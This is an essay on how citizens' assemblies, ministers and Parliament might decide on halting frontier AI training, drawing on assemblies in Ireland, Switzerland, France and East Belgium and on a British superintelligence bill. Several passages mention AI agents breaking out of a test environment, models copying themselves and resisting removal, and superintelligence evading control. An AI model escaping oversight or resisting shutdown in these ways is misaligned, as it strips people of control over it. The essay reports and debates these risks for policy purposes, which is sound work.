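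Ireland's Citizens' Assembly received more than 13,000 submissions on the abortion amendment, about 117 from organised groups, and did not have time to hear every group. It used a form to ask members which three pro-life and three pro-choice groups they wanted to hear (Citizens' Assembly, 2017), and its chair, Mary Laffoy, made the final choice. She told a parliamentary committee that she had considered the members' preferences, how closely a group's submission dealt with the amendment, whether it contained anything new, and the need for balance (Oireachtas, 2017). She invited 17 groups and said she regretted having to disappoint the others.

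All the groups followed the same rules. In an information note, the Citizens' Assembly (2017) asked each group for a paper of no more than five pages, with full references, and a short account of its aims, membership and whom it represented. One speaker from each group then had ten minutes, and Assembly members asked questions afterwards. Staff reserved the right to "clarify any incorrect claims", according to The Journal, an Irish news site. The sessions lasted all day on Sunday, 5 March 2017, and anyone could watch them live.

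The speeches took less than three of the roughly 80 hours that members spent at the assembly. The time limit applied equally to both sides, though a campaigner might find so little time insulting. Without a limit, the 17 groups could have filled a second weekend. Members also had the five-page papers, and they could use the questions to spend longer on whatever they found doubtful.

Campaigners on both sides had concerns about Laffoy's choices. The Abortion Rights Campaign supported the pro-choice groups on the list but asked to speak as well, so that members would hear from the people whose rights were at stake. On the pro-life side, the Iona Institute planned to use part of its ten minutes to raise concerns about the process and some of the invited speakers, according to The Irish Catholic's *Pro-life groups invited to address the Citizens' Assembly on abortion*. An assembly on AI should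 let campaigns use their time this way. Their criticism may be right, and members who have sat through the process are well placed to judge it.

Of the members who voted, 87% opposed keeping the constitutional provision in full, and 64% thought abortion should be lawful whatever the reason, within time limits that they also voted on. Nobody can tell how much the groups influenced these votes. They spoke on the fourth weekend, after members had heard most of the expert evidence and recordings of six women affected by the amendment, and the votes took place on the fifth.

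This order would be harder to copy for AI. Laffoy wanted members to hear neutral facts first, so she chose medical and legal experts for their impartiality. She made an exception for ethics, where a pro-life and a pro-choice speaker each argued their case. An AI assembly would need a much bigger exception. A lawyer can explain what a constitution permits without taking sides on abortion, but AI specialists disagree about whether superintelligence is near, whether anyone could control it and how likely it is to kill people, and those disagreements make up most of the dispute over a halt. If the organisers gave the opening weekend to an expert who thought extinction was a fantasy, PauseAI's ten minutes on the fourth weekend would come too late. The organisers would need to start with experts who disagree with each other and tell members about the disagreement.

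Ireland was also able to sort its groups into two camps, which would be harder with AI. Critics of AI companies want anything from a permanent ban on training to payment for illustrators, and some think superintelligence is a distraction. Defenders of continued development disagree among themselves about regulation. If organisers gave "the critics" half the time, the assembly might not hear from anyone who wants training to stop. Organisers should instead list the answers members could give to the assembly's question and find a speaker for each.

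### Assemblies on AI

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the fullest record of a citizens' assembly on AI. It describes four days of meetings in November 2025 at EPFL, a federal technology university in Lausanne, in French-speaking Switzerland. The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva, and the association Demoscan designed the process.

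The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire, and 177 of those offered to attend all four days. The organisers picked 40 of these volunteers by a lottery that adjusted each person's chances to make the group more like the population. This adjustment partly corrected for self-selection. Graduates made up 44% of those who answered the questionnaire, 49% of the volunteers and 37.5% of the final group. The adjustment could not correct for the nine in ten who never replied, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

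On the first day, Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI works, what resources it needs and what Switzerland was doing. Two members of the national parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. The next day, members heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of CH++, an organisation he co-founded to promote technological competence in Swiss politics. The EPFL AI Center does not name any campaign for a halt among the speakers.

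Members could have proposed a halt themselves, because they chose their own subjects. They identified eight groups of issues on the first weekend and reduced them to five on the second: the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI output, and responsible practice. The organisers counted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for human-made work, stronger copyright and a task force against cybercrime. Members did not propose a halt, and they did propose secure funding for AI research and development, naming EPFL as one possible recipient.

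Members were more uneasy in their preamble. They wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics" and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

The assembly's 40 ordinary members did not call for a halt after studying AI for four days, but as far as the published account shows, nobody had put the case for one to them. Opponents of a halt therefore can't fairly cite the result as a rejection. Switzerland also has no frontier AI company, so a Swiss assembly might see little point in asking its own government to stop training that happens in California. Still, members could choose their issues freely and had seen AI in the news for years, so campaigners can't assume that a single speaker from PauseAI would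 have changed the result.

Members came away with a more favourable view of AI on average. They may have learned that some of their fears were exaggerated, or they may have absorbed the outlook of the people who taught them, and we can't tell which from an exit survey. Their rating of EPFL's neutrality, 9.8 out of 11, is good evidence that they felt no pressure. It is weaker evidence that the speakers covered every serious position, since people new to a subject don't know which positions are missing. A future organiser could split the members at random for one session, have only half of them hear a speaker who favours a halt, and compare the two groups' views before the other half hears the same case.

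Earlier panels had also kept to how people should use or govern AI. In November 2023 Connected by Data, a British campaign group, brought 11 people to events around the government's AI Safety Summit. Their recommendations included a global governing body for AI, a stronger role for citizens and help for workers. Belgium's government convened 60 people in 2024 to say what they wanted from European AI policy. Neither group recommended a halt. Meta's online forums in 2023 and 2024 each had more than 1,000 participants, but the company asked questions such as whether chatbots should be open about what they are and how long they should keep data. Participants who thought Meta should stop training new models had no obvious place to say so.

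Biotechnology forums followed the same pattern. Levidow (2022) compared several in Europe and described the 1994 British forum as having a "risk-benefit framework". Within such a framework, people discuss how to make a technology safe enough and may never discuss whether anyone should pursue it. Bogner (2012), in *The Paradox of Participation Experiments*, compares this kind of lay participation to a laboratory experiment, because professionals assemble the participants and control the conditions. boasblogs' *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy* (2025) goes further and calls citizens' assemblies "technocratic population management". That description is too harsh for Ireland, where members helped to choose the witnesses and draft the ballot papers, but it is a fair warning about any AI assembly that a laboratory, a ministry or a campaign runs without its critics.

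### What should an assembly on AI decide?

In August 2026, Hélène Landemore set out a much larger plan in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. She is a political theorist at Yale and Oxford who has helped design citizens' assemblies. The month before, more than 200 economists and AI researchers had called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act on AI. Landemore objected that their statement mentioned the public only as a beneficiary.

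Landemore's plan has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last. First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do for them, if anything, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI systems would turn the answers into draft principles within months. Next, people from around the world would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold citizens' assemblies and, where possible, referendums, leading up to a global assembly. The principles would have no legal force, but Landemore hopes that ignoring them would damage a government's reputation, as ignoring the Universal Declaration of Human Rights sometimes does.

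Landemore begins with the companies because only they can reach so many people so quickly. In one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, that the models summarising their answers often reflect more extreme values than the average person's, and that the companies would control those models. Her later tiers are partly meant to correct these problems in the first.

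Those concessions are serious for people who want a halt. The first tier would leave out anyone who refuses to use AI on principle, and such people are probably more likely than average to want development to stop. The companies whose work they want stopped would ask the questions and summarise the answers. The question "What should it never be allowed to do?" prompts answers about uses, such as weapons or surveillance. It would help to add a direct question about whether companies should go on building stronger systems, and to give campaigns and independent researchers the anonymised answers so that they could check the summary. Even then, the national assemblies would be the first stage at which PauseAI could put its case to people who had time to question it.

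*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026), a narrower proposal from the same month, divides the work into four tasks. Assemblies are well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it should accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing an AI malfunction as it unfolds, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information that would be dangerous to share. Deciding how to respond to an emergency falls in between. An assembly could set limits in advance, and officials would act within them.

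A halt doesn't fit neatly into any of these. Members would have to make a value judgement about how large a chance of disaster would justify giving up possible cures for disease. They would also need to know whether the next training run carries a chance of one in ten or one in a million, a technical question that 40 residents can't work out over a weekend. They can't leave it entirely to specialists, because specialists disagree about the number. Members would have to decide whom to believe, or what to do when they can't tell.

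An assembly could make conditional recommendations. It might say that training should stop if independent testers find that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, and resume once developers have shown how to prevent this. Testers would determine whether the conditions had been met, and a later panel could review whether officials had kept to the terms. AI changes quickly, but a recommendation about what a model can do stays useful when a new model comes out. PauseAI might object that by the time a model meets the condition for stopping, it may be too late to stop, and members should hear that objection before they set the condition.

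### A remit that leaves room for a halt

Suppose the British government convened 40 people to consider frontier AI. Officials might draft the assembly's remit in either of these ways.

| | Neutral remit | Biased remit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What, if anything, should the government do about the development of AI systems more capable than today's? | How can Britain lead the world in safe frontier AI? |
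| Permitted answers | Carry on as now, add new rules, halt for a fixed time or until conditions are met, halt permanently, or something else | Any safeguards that allow the industry to keep growing |
| Witnesses | Speakers for each answer, named by people who support it | Developers, government testers and independent engineers |
| Reasons members must give | For a halt, which systems it covers, what would end it and whether Britain should act alone; for continuing, which risks are acceptable and what would change members' minds | What each safeguard would cost developers |

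Someone who decides that nobody should build these systems can't answer the question in the biased version, even though it sounds reasonable and officials could write it in good faith. A campaign could bias the remit just as badly by asking how Britain should stop companies from building AI that could kill everyone. That wording would settle in advance the main thing that members need to judge. Before the assembly opens, the organisers could show the draft to people on every side and ask each of them to write down their preferred answer. If any of them has to dispute the question first, the draft needs more work.

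Different remits can produce different but accurate figures from the same members with the same opinions. Suppose that after hearing the evidence, 22 of the 40 members want some kind of halt, 12 want new rules and six want no change. Under the neutral remit, 55% call for a halt. The biased remit lets members vote only on safeguards, so the 34 who want something stricter than the present system all back compulsory testing, and the government announces that 85% of the assembly supports safe development.

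A neutral question can still produce a misleading result if the ballot is badly designed. Suppose nine of the 22 want a temporary pause, eight want a halt until certain conditions are met and five want a permanent ban. If members each choose one option from a single list, new rules come first with 12 votes, although most members want some form of halt. Ireland's assembly avoided this by voting in stages. Members first decided whether to keep the constitutional provision in full, then what should happen to it. They also helped design the ballot papers, on a weekend that Laffoy had added to avoid rushing.

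An AI assembly could likewise vote first on whether there should be a halt and then on what kind. It would also need a final vote between the chosen version and no halt. If that version were a six-month pause and the five members who wanted a permanent ban refused to accept it, support would drop from 22 to 17 and the pause would fail. The assembly should then report both the first and final votes. A minister would learn that most members wanted development to stop but could not agree on terms, and the campaigns would know what they still had to settle among themselves.

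## What does an institution owe in reply?

When a citizens' assembly recommends a halt, the minister who receives its report can accept the recommendation, refuse it, or thank the members and promise to think about it. The third option only acknowledges that the minister received their case. Accepting or refusing is a response, which people can use to decide whether to bring new evidence, try another body or vote against the government.

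A reply counts as a response only if it meets five conditions, whether or not it grants the demand and however friendly it is. It has to address the demand people made, so a minister who answers a call to stop training by describing how regulators supervise chatbots has not responded. It must give reasons that opponents could show to be wrong. PauseAI could look for evidence against the claim that American companies would ignore a British pause, for example, but nobody can refute "we take safety seriously". The reply should make clear what will change, even if the answer is nothing. It should arrive by a date people knew in advance, because a developer can finish a training run while ministers are still considering whether to stop it. It should also come from someone with the authority to act on it.

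### British ministers on superintelligence

MPs and peers can send written questions to ministers, whose answers go on the public record. Between November 2025 and March 2026, technology ministers Baroness Lloyd, in the Lords, and Kanishka Narayan, in the Commons, answered at least seven questions about superintelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or loss of control. In the first answer, Lloyd wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about AGI and superintelligence but that the government must take the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Ministers repeated that sentence three times before Christmas, and Narayan used it again on 21 January 2026 about AGI alone.

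| Answered | What the member asked | What the minister replied |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Has the government assessed the risk of superintelligent AI to national security? | The AI Security Institute is building evidence on the risks. Lloyd did not mention an assessment. |
| 12 November 2025 | Which powers over dangerous superintelligent AI is the government considering? | Existing rules cover AI, and the government will take further steps where required. Lloyd named no new power. |
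| 3 December 2025 | How will the department monitor superintelligence and regulate it? | The institute is building evidence, and the government will take further steps where required. |
| 17 December 2025 | What is the government's assessment of the risks from superintelligent AI? | The institute is building evidence, including on weapons and loss of control. Lloyd did not say how large the risks are. |
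| 5 March 2026 | How does the department define loss of control, and do other departments share the definition? | Many experts take the possibility seriously, and the institute is researching it. Narayan gave no definition. |

The answers of 3 and 17 December share two identical paragraphs, although one question was about regulation and the other about risk. Narayan also answered a question about AI that evades human control on 17 December, and he reused a sentence from that answer in March.

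A government whose policy has not changed should give the same answer in December as in November, and standard wording stops ministers from contradicting one another. But officials used the standard paragraphs to reply to questions that those paragraphs did not answer. Baroness Eaton asked whether the government had carried out a risk assessment, and Lloyd replied without making clear whether it had. Ministers did better on timing and authority. They replied within 14 days in every case where the record gives both dates, and they were the people responsible for the policy.

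None of the seven questions asked about a ban, so it would be unfair to criticise ministers for not discussing one. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) had already proposed making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal while leaving companies free to develop specialised AI. A sympathetic MP could have asked whether the government would adopt that proposal and, if not, why not. If ministers had replied to that question with the standard paragraphs, they would have looked evasive.

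Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked directly for an international moratorium when he opened the Lords debate of 29 January 2026. Some peers replied with reasons that a campaign can dispute (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump would obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought nobody could enforce one. Lord Markham argued that nuclear weapons require large, visible facilities, whereas North Korea could develop superintelligence in secret while Britain restricted itself. Campaigners could answer Markham that Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, or dispute how easily anyone could hide the computers.

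Lloyd's reply did not contain the word "moratorium". Hersey took Lloyd's closing argument about global leadership as a dismissal. Lloyd probably meant it as one, but supporters of a moratorium had to infer that.

The government's position is more coherent than these answers make it look. Ministers expect large benefits from AI and think most of its risks depend on how people use it. They therefore want the regulators who already know each sector to deal with it "at the point of use", as Lloyd put it three days before the moratorium debate in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). They also want evidence before they act, because the technology's course is uncertain. The AI Security Institute supplies that evidence, and by January it had tested more than 30 models by working closely with the companies. Lloyd added that a country that builds AI has more say over how it develops.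 Narayan replied in March that the government would legislate where evidence revealed serious gaps. According to Westminster Brief, when an MP asked him in May for enforceable, internationally agreed standards, he pointed to rules at the point of use, new powers over chatbots and the institute's work.

Critics had already attacked the weakest part of this defence. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told Lloyd in the moratorium debate that nobody could regulate how people use a system more intelligent than the regulator. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that the institute tests models only if companies agree and could not protect Britain from a superintelligent system built elsewhere. Alex Sobel, writing in PoliticsHome, quoted the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet.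 Ministers may have good replies to all three points, but Lloyd did not give Clement-Jones one.

They also did not explain a change of policy. In January 2025 the government still intended to introduce binding requirements for the few companies developing the most powerful models, according to a written answer from UK Parliament (2025). By March 2026 it said it would legislate "where needed". Officials may have concluded that the earlier plan was premature, but people who had relied on it were entitled to hear why it had changed.

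A proper refusal could have been short. Lloyd could have told Hunt that the government would not propose a moratorium that year because it did not expect the United States or China to comply. She could have added that it would reconsider if the institute found a model able to resist being shut down, and promised to report back by July. Campaigners would have disliked the answer but would have known which claim to dispute. The government's later refusal to back the superintelligence bill came closer to this standard, because it at least gave a reason opponents can challenge, that Britain would lose access to the best models.

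### A promise to pass proposals on "without filter"

President Emmanuel Macron of France made a much bigger promise than any British minister has made on AI. After the yellow vest protests, which began over a fuel tax, he announced a Citizens' Convention for Climate. Organisers drew 150 people by lot, and they met from October 2019 to June 2020 to work out how France could cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They made 149 proposals.

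Macron had said he would pass the convention's work on "without filter". Thierry Pech, who co-chaired the committee that ran the convention, describes a narrower promise, that the president would submit the most finished proposals without filter to a referendum or to parliament (Pech and Pisani-Ferry, 2020, *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*). *Lessons from the French Citizens' Climate Convention* (Verfassungsblog, 2021) explains that people could take this as a commitment to adopt the proposals unchanged, or as a warning that only legally watertight ones would go forward. The prime minister's formal letter committed the government only "to give a public response". Macron could not have guaranteed adoption, since under the French constitution only parliament votes on laws.

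Macron rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He promised to carry out all the others, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. When people later accused him of breaking his word, he said he did not have to treat what 150 citizens had written as "the Bible or the Koran".

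Assessments of how well he kept his word differ. The government published its own figures in early 2021, which Natura Sciences reported. That June the political scientist Dimitri Courant, who had observed the convention, gave a far less favourable count in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate* (2021). *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) gives the most recent count.

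| Count | Implemented | Changed or still under way | Rejected or not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government, early 2021 | 75 measures (50%) | 71 measures (48%) | 3 measures (2%) |
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

Timing explains part of the difference. Courant counted while the main climate bill was still before parliament, and Averchenkova and her colleagues could include four more years of policy. But the government's figures came out before Courant's and were much higher, so the people counting must also have disagreed about what it means to implement a proposal.

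The convention, for example, wanted an extra €1.1 billion a year for rail until 2027. The government announced €4.75 billion, but Réseau Action Climat (2020), a network of environmental groups, calculated that only €650 million of it was new investment, less than the convention had wanted for a single year. Members had also proposed a ban on advertising that people have not chosen to see. The government's bill stopped well short of a ban, out of respect for freedom of expression, business freedom and property rights, but gave consumers and local councils more control over advertising. A table from the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat (2021) lists the result as "partially implemented", though somebody who wanted the ban could just as reasonably call it a refusal.

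The same thing could easily happen to a proposed halt. If an assembly recommended a pause in frontier training and ministers introduced compulsory safety tests, they could report that they had partly implemented the recommendation, even though no company had stopped training. To prevent this, the reply should quote each recommendation beside what the government will do, and list any part the government has left out.

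In February 2021 the convention's members gave the government 3 out of 10. Averchenkova and her colleagues were more positive in the 2025 study, concluding that the convention had influenced policy more than people generally assumed and that several of its ideas were new to political debate. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. A halt is the strictest kind of regulation, so its supporters should expect resistance, but they can improve their chances by working out the terms in detail.

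Macron might have disappointed people less if he had promised only what the prime minister's letter offered, though some would still have waited a long time. In May 2021 the MP Paula Forteza asked the environment minister about the "without filter" promise on behalf of a citizen, Adrien Heinzelmeier, and she renewed the question the following January. The Assemblée nationale's record of the question, *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021), shows that it lapsed with the parliamentary term in June 2022, 13 months after it was published.

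### A parliament that has to give reasons

The parliament of German-speaking Ostbelgien (East Belgium), a region of about 77,000 people, makes laws on subjects such as education and health. In February 2019 it voted unanimously to create a permanent system of citizens' assemblies and to require itself to answer them.

Niessen and Reuchamps (2020), who helped design the procedure, describe it in *Institutionalising Citizen Deliberation in Parliament*. Members of an assembly present their recommendations at a public meeting of the relevant parliamentary committee. The committee and the responsible minister then prepare an opinion on every recommendation, explaining whether and how they will carry it out. The law does not oblige them to follow any recommendation, but they must justify each refusal. The assembly's members discuss the opinion with the politicians at a second public meeting, and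 a year later they all meet again to review progress. In between, the permanent citizens' council tracks what the politicians are doing.

Members of the housing assembly presented their 45 ideas on 18 March 2022 and had the committee's opinion within 15 weeks, by 1 July, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*. Twenty of the ideas led to changes. *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact* reports that half of the 14 recommendations from an earlier assembly on care had an effect. Across the two assemblies, just under half of the proposals had an effect. Courant's count for France in 2021 was almost the same, at 47%, including proposals that the government had weakened.

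Yet Anna Stuers, who runs the Belgian system's secretariat, says members felt that politicians took them seriously, which she credits to the detailed reasons they received for refusals. Stuers is not a neutral judge of her own programme, and it is easier to agree about care homes than about a country's whole climate policy. Still, the comparison suggests that what politicians promise, and how they explain a refusal, may affect people's satisfaction as much as the number of proposals they adopt. Citizens can also ask for more later. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) reports that one assembly proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools in 2022, and that a later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

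Vivant Ostbelgien (2019), a small anti-establishment party, objected from the start that politicians could still reject any recommendation, and that a duty to give reasons did not change who held power. The party was right, and a campaign that wants a binding assembly will not be satisfied with the Belgian model. But politicians who have to defend a refusal face to face, and return a year later, will find it harder to give a stock reply.

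The duty to reply covers recommendations from assemblies, not letters from campaigns, though a campaign can suggest a topic. Parliament has dropped the requirement that suggestions have 100 signatures because few met it, according to *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025). Halting frontier AI is far outside a small region's powers, but the council can choose such a subject if parliament's leadership agrees. The politicians then debate the principle rather than immediate measures.

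### Do reasons help people to accept losing?

Psychologists have some evidence that people mind an unwelcome decision less if someone has listened to them. In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment in which students had to meet a work target. Students who could comment before the experimenter set the target rated the procedure fairest. Those who could comment only afterwards, when the target could no longer change, still rated it fairer than students who had no say. This is a problem for anyone who judges a hearing by how participants feel, because they may be pleased with one that could not have changed the decision.

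Explanations help too. John Shaw, Eric Wild and Jason Colquitt combined 54 samples in 2003, many of them from workplaces, and found that people who received an adequate explanation thought a decision fairer and were less inclined to retaliate, especially when the decision had gone against them. Excuses, where the decision-maker claims to have had no choice, worked better than justifications, where the decision-maker accepts responsibility and defends the choice. If that carries over to politics, ministers who say no single country can stop AI may calm people more than ministers who argue that development is worth the risk, even if the excuse is false.

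But politics may be different. In a study published in 2017, David Broockman and Daniel Butler worked with American state legislators who sent constituents letters about their positions. Constituents did not think less of a legislator for taking a position they had opposed, and it made no difference whether the letter gave detailed reasons or hardly any. In 2019, Peter Esaiasson and three Swedish colleagues concluded from a large set of experiments that people's willingness to accept a decision depends overwhelmingly on whether they like the outcome. Fair procedures also had an effect, but a much smaller one.

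In a survey experiment with 3,102 Belgians, published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared decisions politicians made alone with decisions made after consulting a citizens' panel. Consultation increased political support if the government adopted the panel's recommendations and reduced it if the government did not. A minister who is certain to refuse a halt may therefore lose more trust by convening an assembly on it than by refusing at once.

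Silence may discourage people from trying again. On FixMyStreet, a British website for reporting potholes and similar problems, people whose first report was successful were 57% more likely to submit a second, as Fredrik Sjoberg, Jonathan Mellon and Tiago Peixoto found in 2017. But a report counted as successful only if the problem was fixed, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a reply. None of these studies compares a reasoned refusal, a bare refusal and silence among people who believe the decision could kill them. PauseAI's members are likely to be harder to reconcile to an unwelcome decision than students with a work target.

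The research gives officials only modest grounds to expect that explaining a refusal will make it acceptable. The better argument for giving reasons is that other people can then check them. If ministers say they are refusing a halt because China would not join one, and China later offers to, MPs and voters can ask why the policy has not changed. They could not do that if ministers had said only that the issue was debated and uncertain.

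### Volume and workload

Officials may worry that a duty to respond would reward whichever campaign sends the most letters and leave them little time for anything else. Workload was a problem even in Ostbelgien, a very small region. It had planned up to three assemblies a year, but Velghe and colleagues report that following up several sets of recommendations at once was too much for the staff and the council. Parliament cut the number to about one a year. Many early recommendations were also too vague to turn into law or asked for things that already existed, so politicians had to spend time working out how to respond.

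A government can limit the work of replying by answering each argument once, as American agencies do with mass comments. It could publish one full, dated statement on a halt, signed by a minister, and refer every later correspondent to it. Officials already reuse text, so the main change would be writing a better text to reuse. They would need to revise it only when someone made a new argument or events such as the Hugging Face break-in undermined an old one. Signature thresholds favour large petitions, but meeting one only secures a reply, and a committee can still hear a small group that has new information.

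A letter that makes a new point may get lost among thousands of others. If officials published a list of the arguments they had identified, campaigners could spot an omission and complain before ministers replied.

Ministers sometimes have good reasons for saying little. If Britain were quietly exploring a treaty with the United States and China, a full account of its thinking might ruin the talks. The minister could still say that the government was withholding some of its thinking for diplomatic reasons and name a date for the next statement. A select committee could hear the rest in private.

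A duty to answer may also raise constitutional problems. Belgium's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, examined a similar plan for Wallonia in 2020. Clarenne (2023), in *Der deutschsprachige Bürgerdialog aus rechtlicher Sicht*, explains that when the Council assessed the plan's legality, it took into account that parliament would not have to debate the recommendations. Ostbelgien's parliament must debate recommendations and give reasons, so Clarenne considers the law's constitutionality unsettled, although one can argue that these duties barely restrict elected members. Britain's Parliament would have less difficulty, because each House can change its own procedures. The Commons could require a minister who refuses an assembly's recommendation to appear before a committee within, say, three months and take questions from the assembly's members.

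## Who can decide on a halt, and how have such decisions been made?

If a minister refuses a halt, Parliament could still pass a ban, and a company could still choose to stop training. But only a body with legal power over a company can force it to stop, and few of the bodies that campaigns approach have that power.

### Bodies that could stop training

Legislatures have the most authority to order a halt. Britain's Parliament can pass any law, so it could impose a halt that would bind every company in the country until Parliament repealed it. The US Congress could almost certainly do the same under its power to regulate interstate commerce. Elected members debate bills in public, can amend them and fund inspectors, and have to defend their votes at the next election. That gives a legislature the best claim to make a decision that could put some people out of work and send others to prison.

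Presidents and ministers can act faster, but they mostly need powers that a legislature has already given them. English judges ruled in 1610 that the Crown cannot create a crime by proclamation, so outside an emergency a British prime minister would have no obvious law under which to halt training. American presidents have broader powers. In October 2023 Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A halt ordered by one leader could end just as suddenly. Ministers see secret intelligence and can act within hours if a model has escaped, so there is a good democratic case for letting them stop something briefly. That case weakens the longer they go without asking the legislature.

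Local councils can often refuse permission for a data centre, but they have no say over what the computers inside it do. St Charles, Missouri, voted in August 2025 to pause new data centres for a year. A pause like this protects residents' water and electricity, and those residents can vote the councillors out. It does little to limit frontier training, because the developer can build in the next county and existing sites keep running.

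In 1976 a city halted some research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists move genes from one organism into another. Harvard was planning a laboratory for these experiments, and some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, then asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the suspension. Meanwhile, a board of residents, most of whom were not scientists, examined the question. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under federal safety rules and some extra local ones, which the council made law. Cambridge could do this because the laboratories were in the city and the scientists wanted to stay there, whereas an AI company could rent computers in another state.

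No country lets a citizens' assembly make national law on its own, but a government can give an assembly real power by promising in advance what will happen to its recommendation. British Columbia did this when it promised a referendum on the electoral system its assembly proposed. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the system, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60%. Members of an assembly on AI would have heard more evidence than most MPs and would have no donors to please. But they would be unelected, and voters who disliked the result could not remove them, which is a strong reason to have a parliament or the electorate confirm their recommendations.

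A referendum gives every voter an equal say on a halt, separately from other issues. Britain can hold a national referendum only if Parliament passes an Act for it, and Parliament can make the result binding. The United States has no national referendums, but Californians can pass a state law by popular vote if campaigners first collect signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all based in California, so a vote there could affect more frontier developers than a vote in almost any country. However, the companies could train models in other states, and Congress could override the result.

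### ControlAI's bill in Parliament

ControlAI chose Parliament, but had to use one of Parliament's weakest procedures. Alex Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech for a new law. The Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* describes these bills as essentially a way to get ten minutes in the Commons chamber at prime time, after Question Time on a Tuesday or Wednesday. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose bills without government backing to raise awareness of an issue.

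By that measure it did well. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the MPs and peers who wrote to the prime minister three days later included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They also wanted Britain to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement.

The government had refused to back a ban on superintelligent AI before Sobel spoke. It remained open to narrower measures on national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Narayan had explained the government's thinking a day earlier. He accepted that AI agents had broken out of a test environment and reached real systems, but thought that existing security practices and proper monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He announced no new restrictions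 on training, but pointed to £115 million for work on AI biosecurity and a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. If he is right about the cause, a ban would be a drastic response to poor security. But he also warned of a significant risk if AI's capabilities outran the techniques for controlling it, which the bill's supporters expect to happen.

Lord Goldsmith, one of the letter's signatories, asked the Foreign Office what it was discussing with other governments about superintelligence. In a reply published by the UK Parliament, Lord Wood described sharing information about risks and chairing an international network on testing advanced AI. He did not mention any talks about a prohibition.

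ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, would make it a crime to intentionally develop superintelligence or recklessly risk developing it. Prosecution would come too late once a system had overpowered the police, so much of the draft covers earlier steps. It names four skills that suggest superintelligence is getting close: breaking into computers, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. Work designed to make an AI system materially better at any of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence. The draft would also ban automated AI research, in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work of building other AI systems without a person approving each main stage.

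Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could have to pay £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would normally have to order the destruction of the models involved. The home secretary would choose important suppliers of computing power, who would have to record who used it, how much they used and, where known, what for. Inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems without letting the developer watch. Ministers would also have to seek a worldwide prohibition and hold at least two ministerial meetings a year on it with other countries.

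The draft covers only work of which a substantial part takes place in Britain. It would affect Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but not a training run that OpenAI carried out entirely in Texas. The draft also has mistakes that MPs would need to correct in committee. For example, the penalty for ignoring the required safety precautions refers to the wrong subsection.

### Why the bill stalled

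When the Commons sat on 13 November, Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first debate and vote on a bill's principles. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) listed it twelfth among 28 private members' bills. MPs have five hours for such bills on a Friday, usually enough for two or three, and they do not appear to have reached Sobel's. Six days later the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake opened a debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

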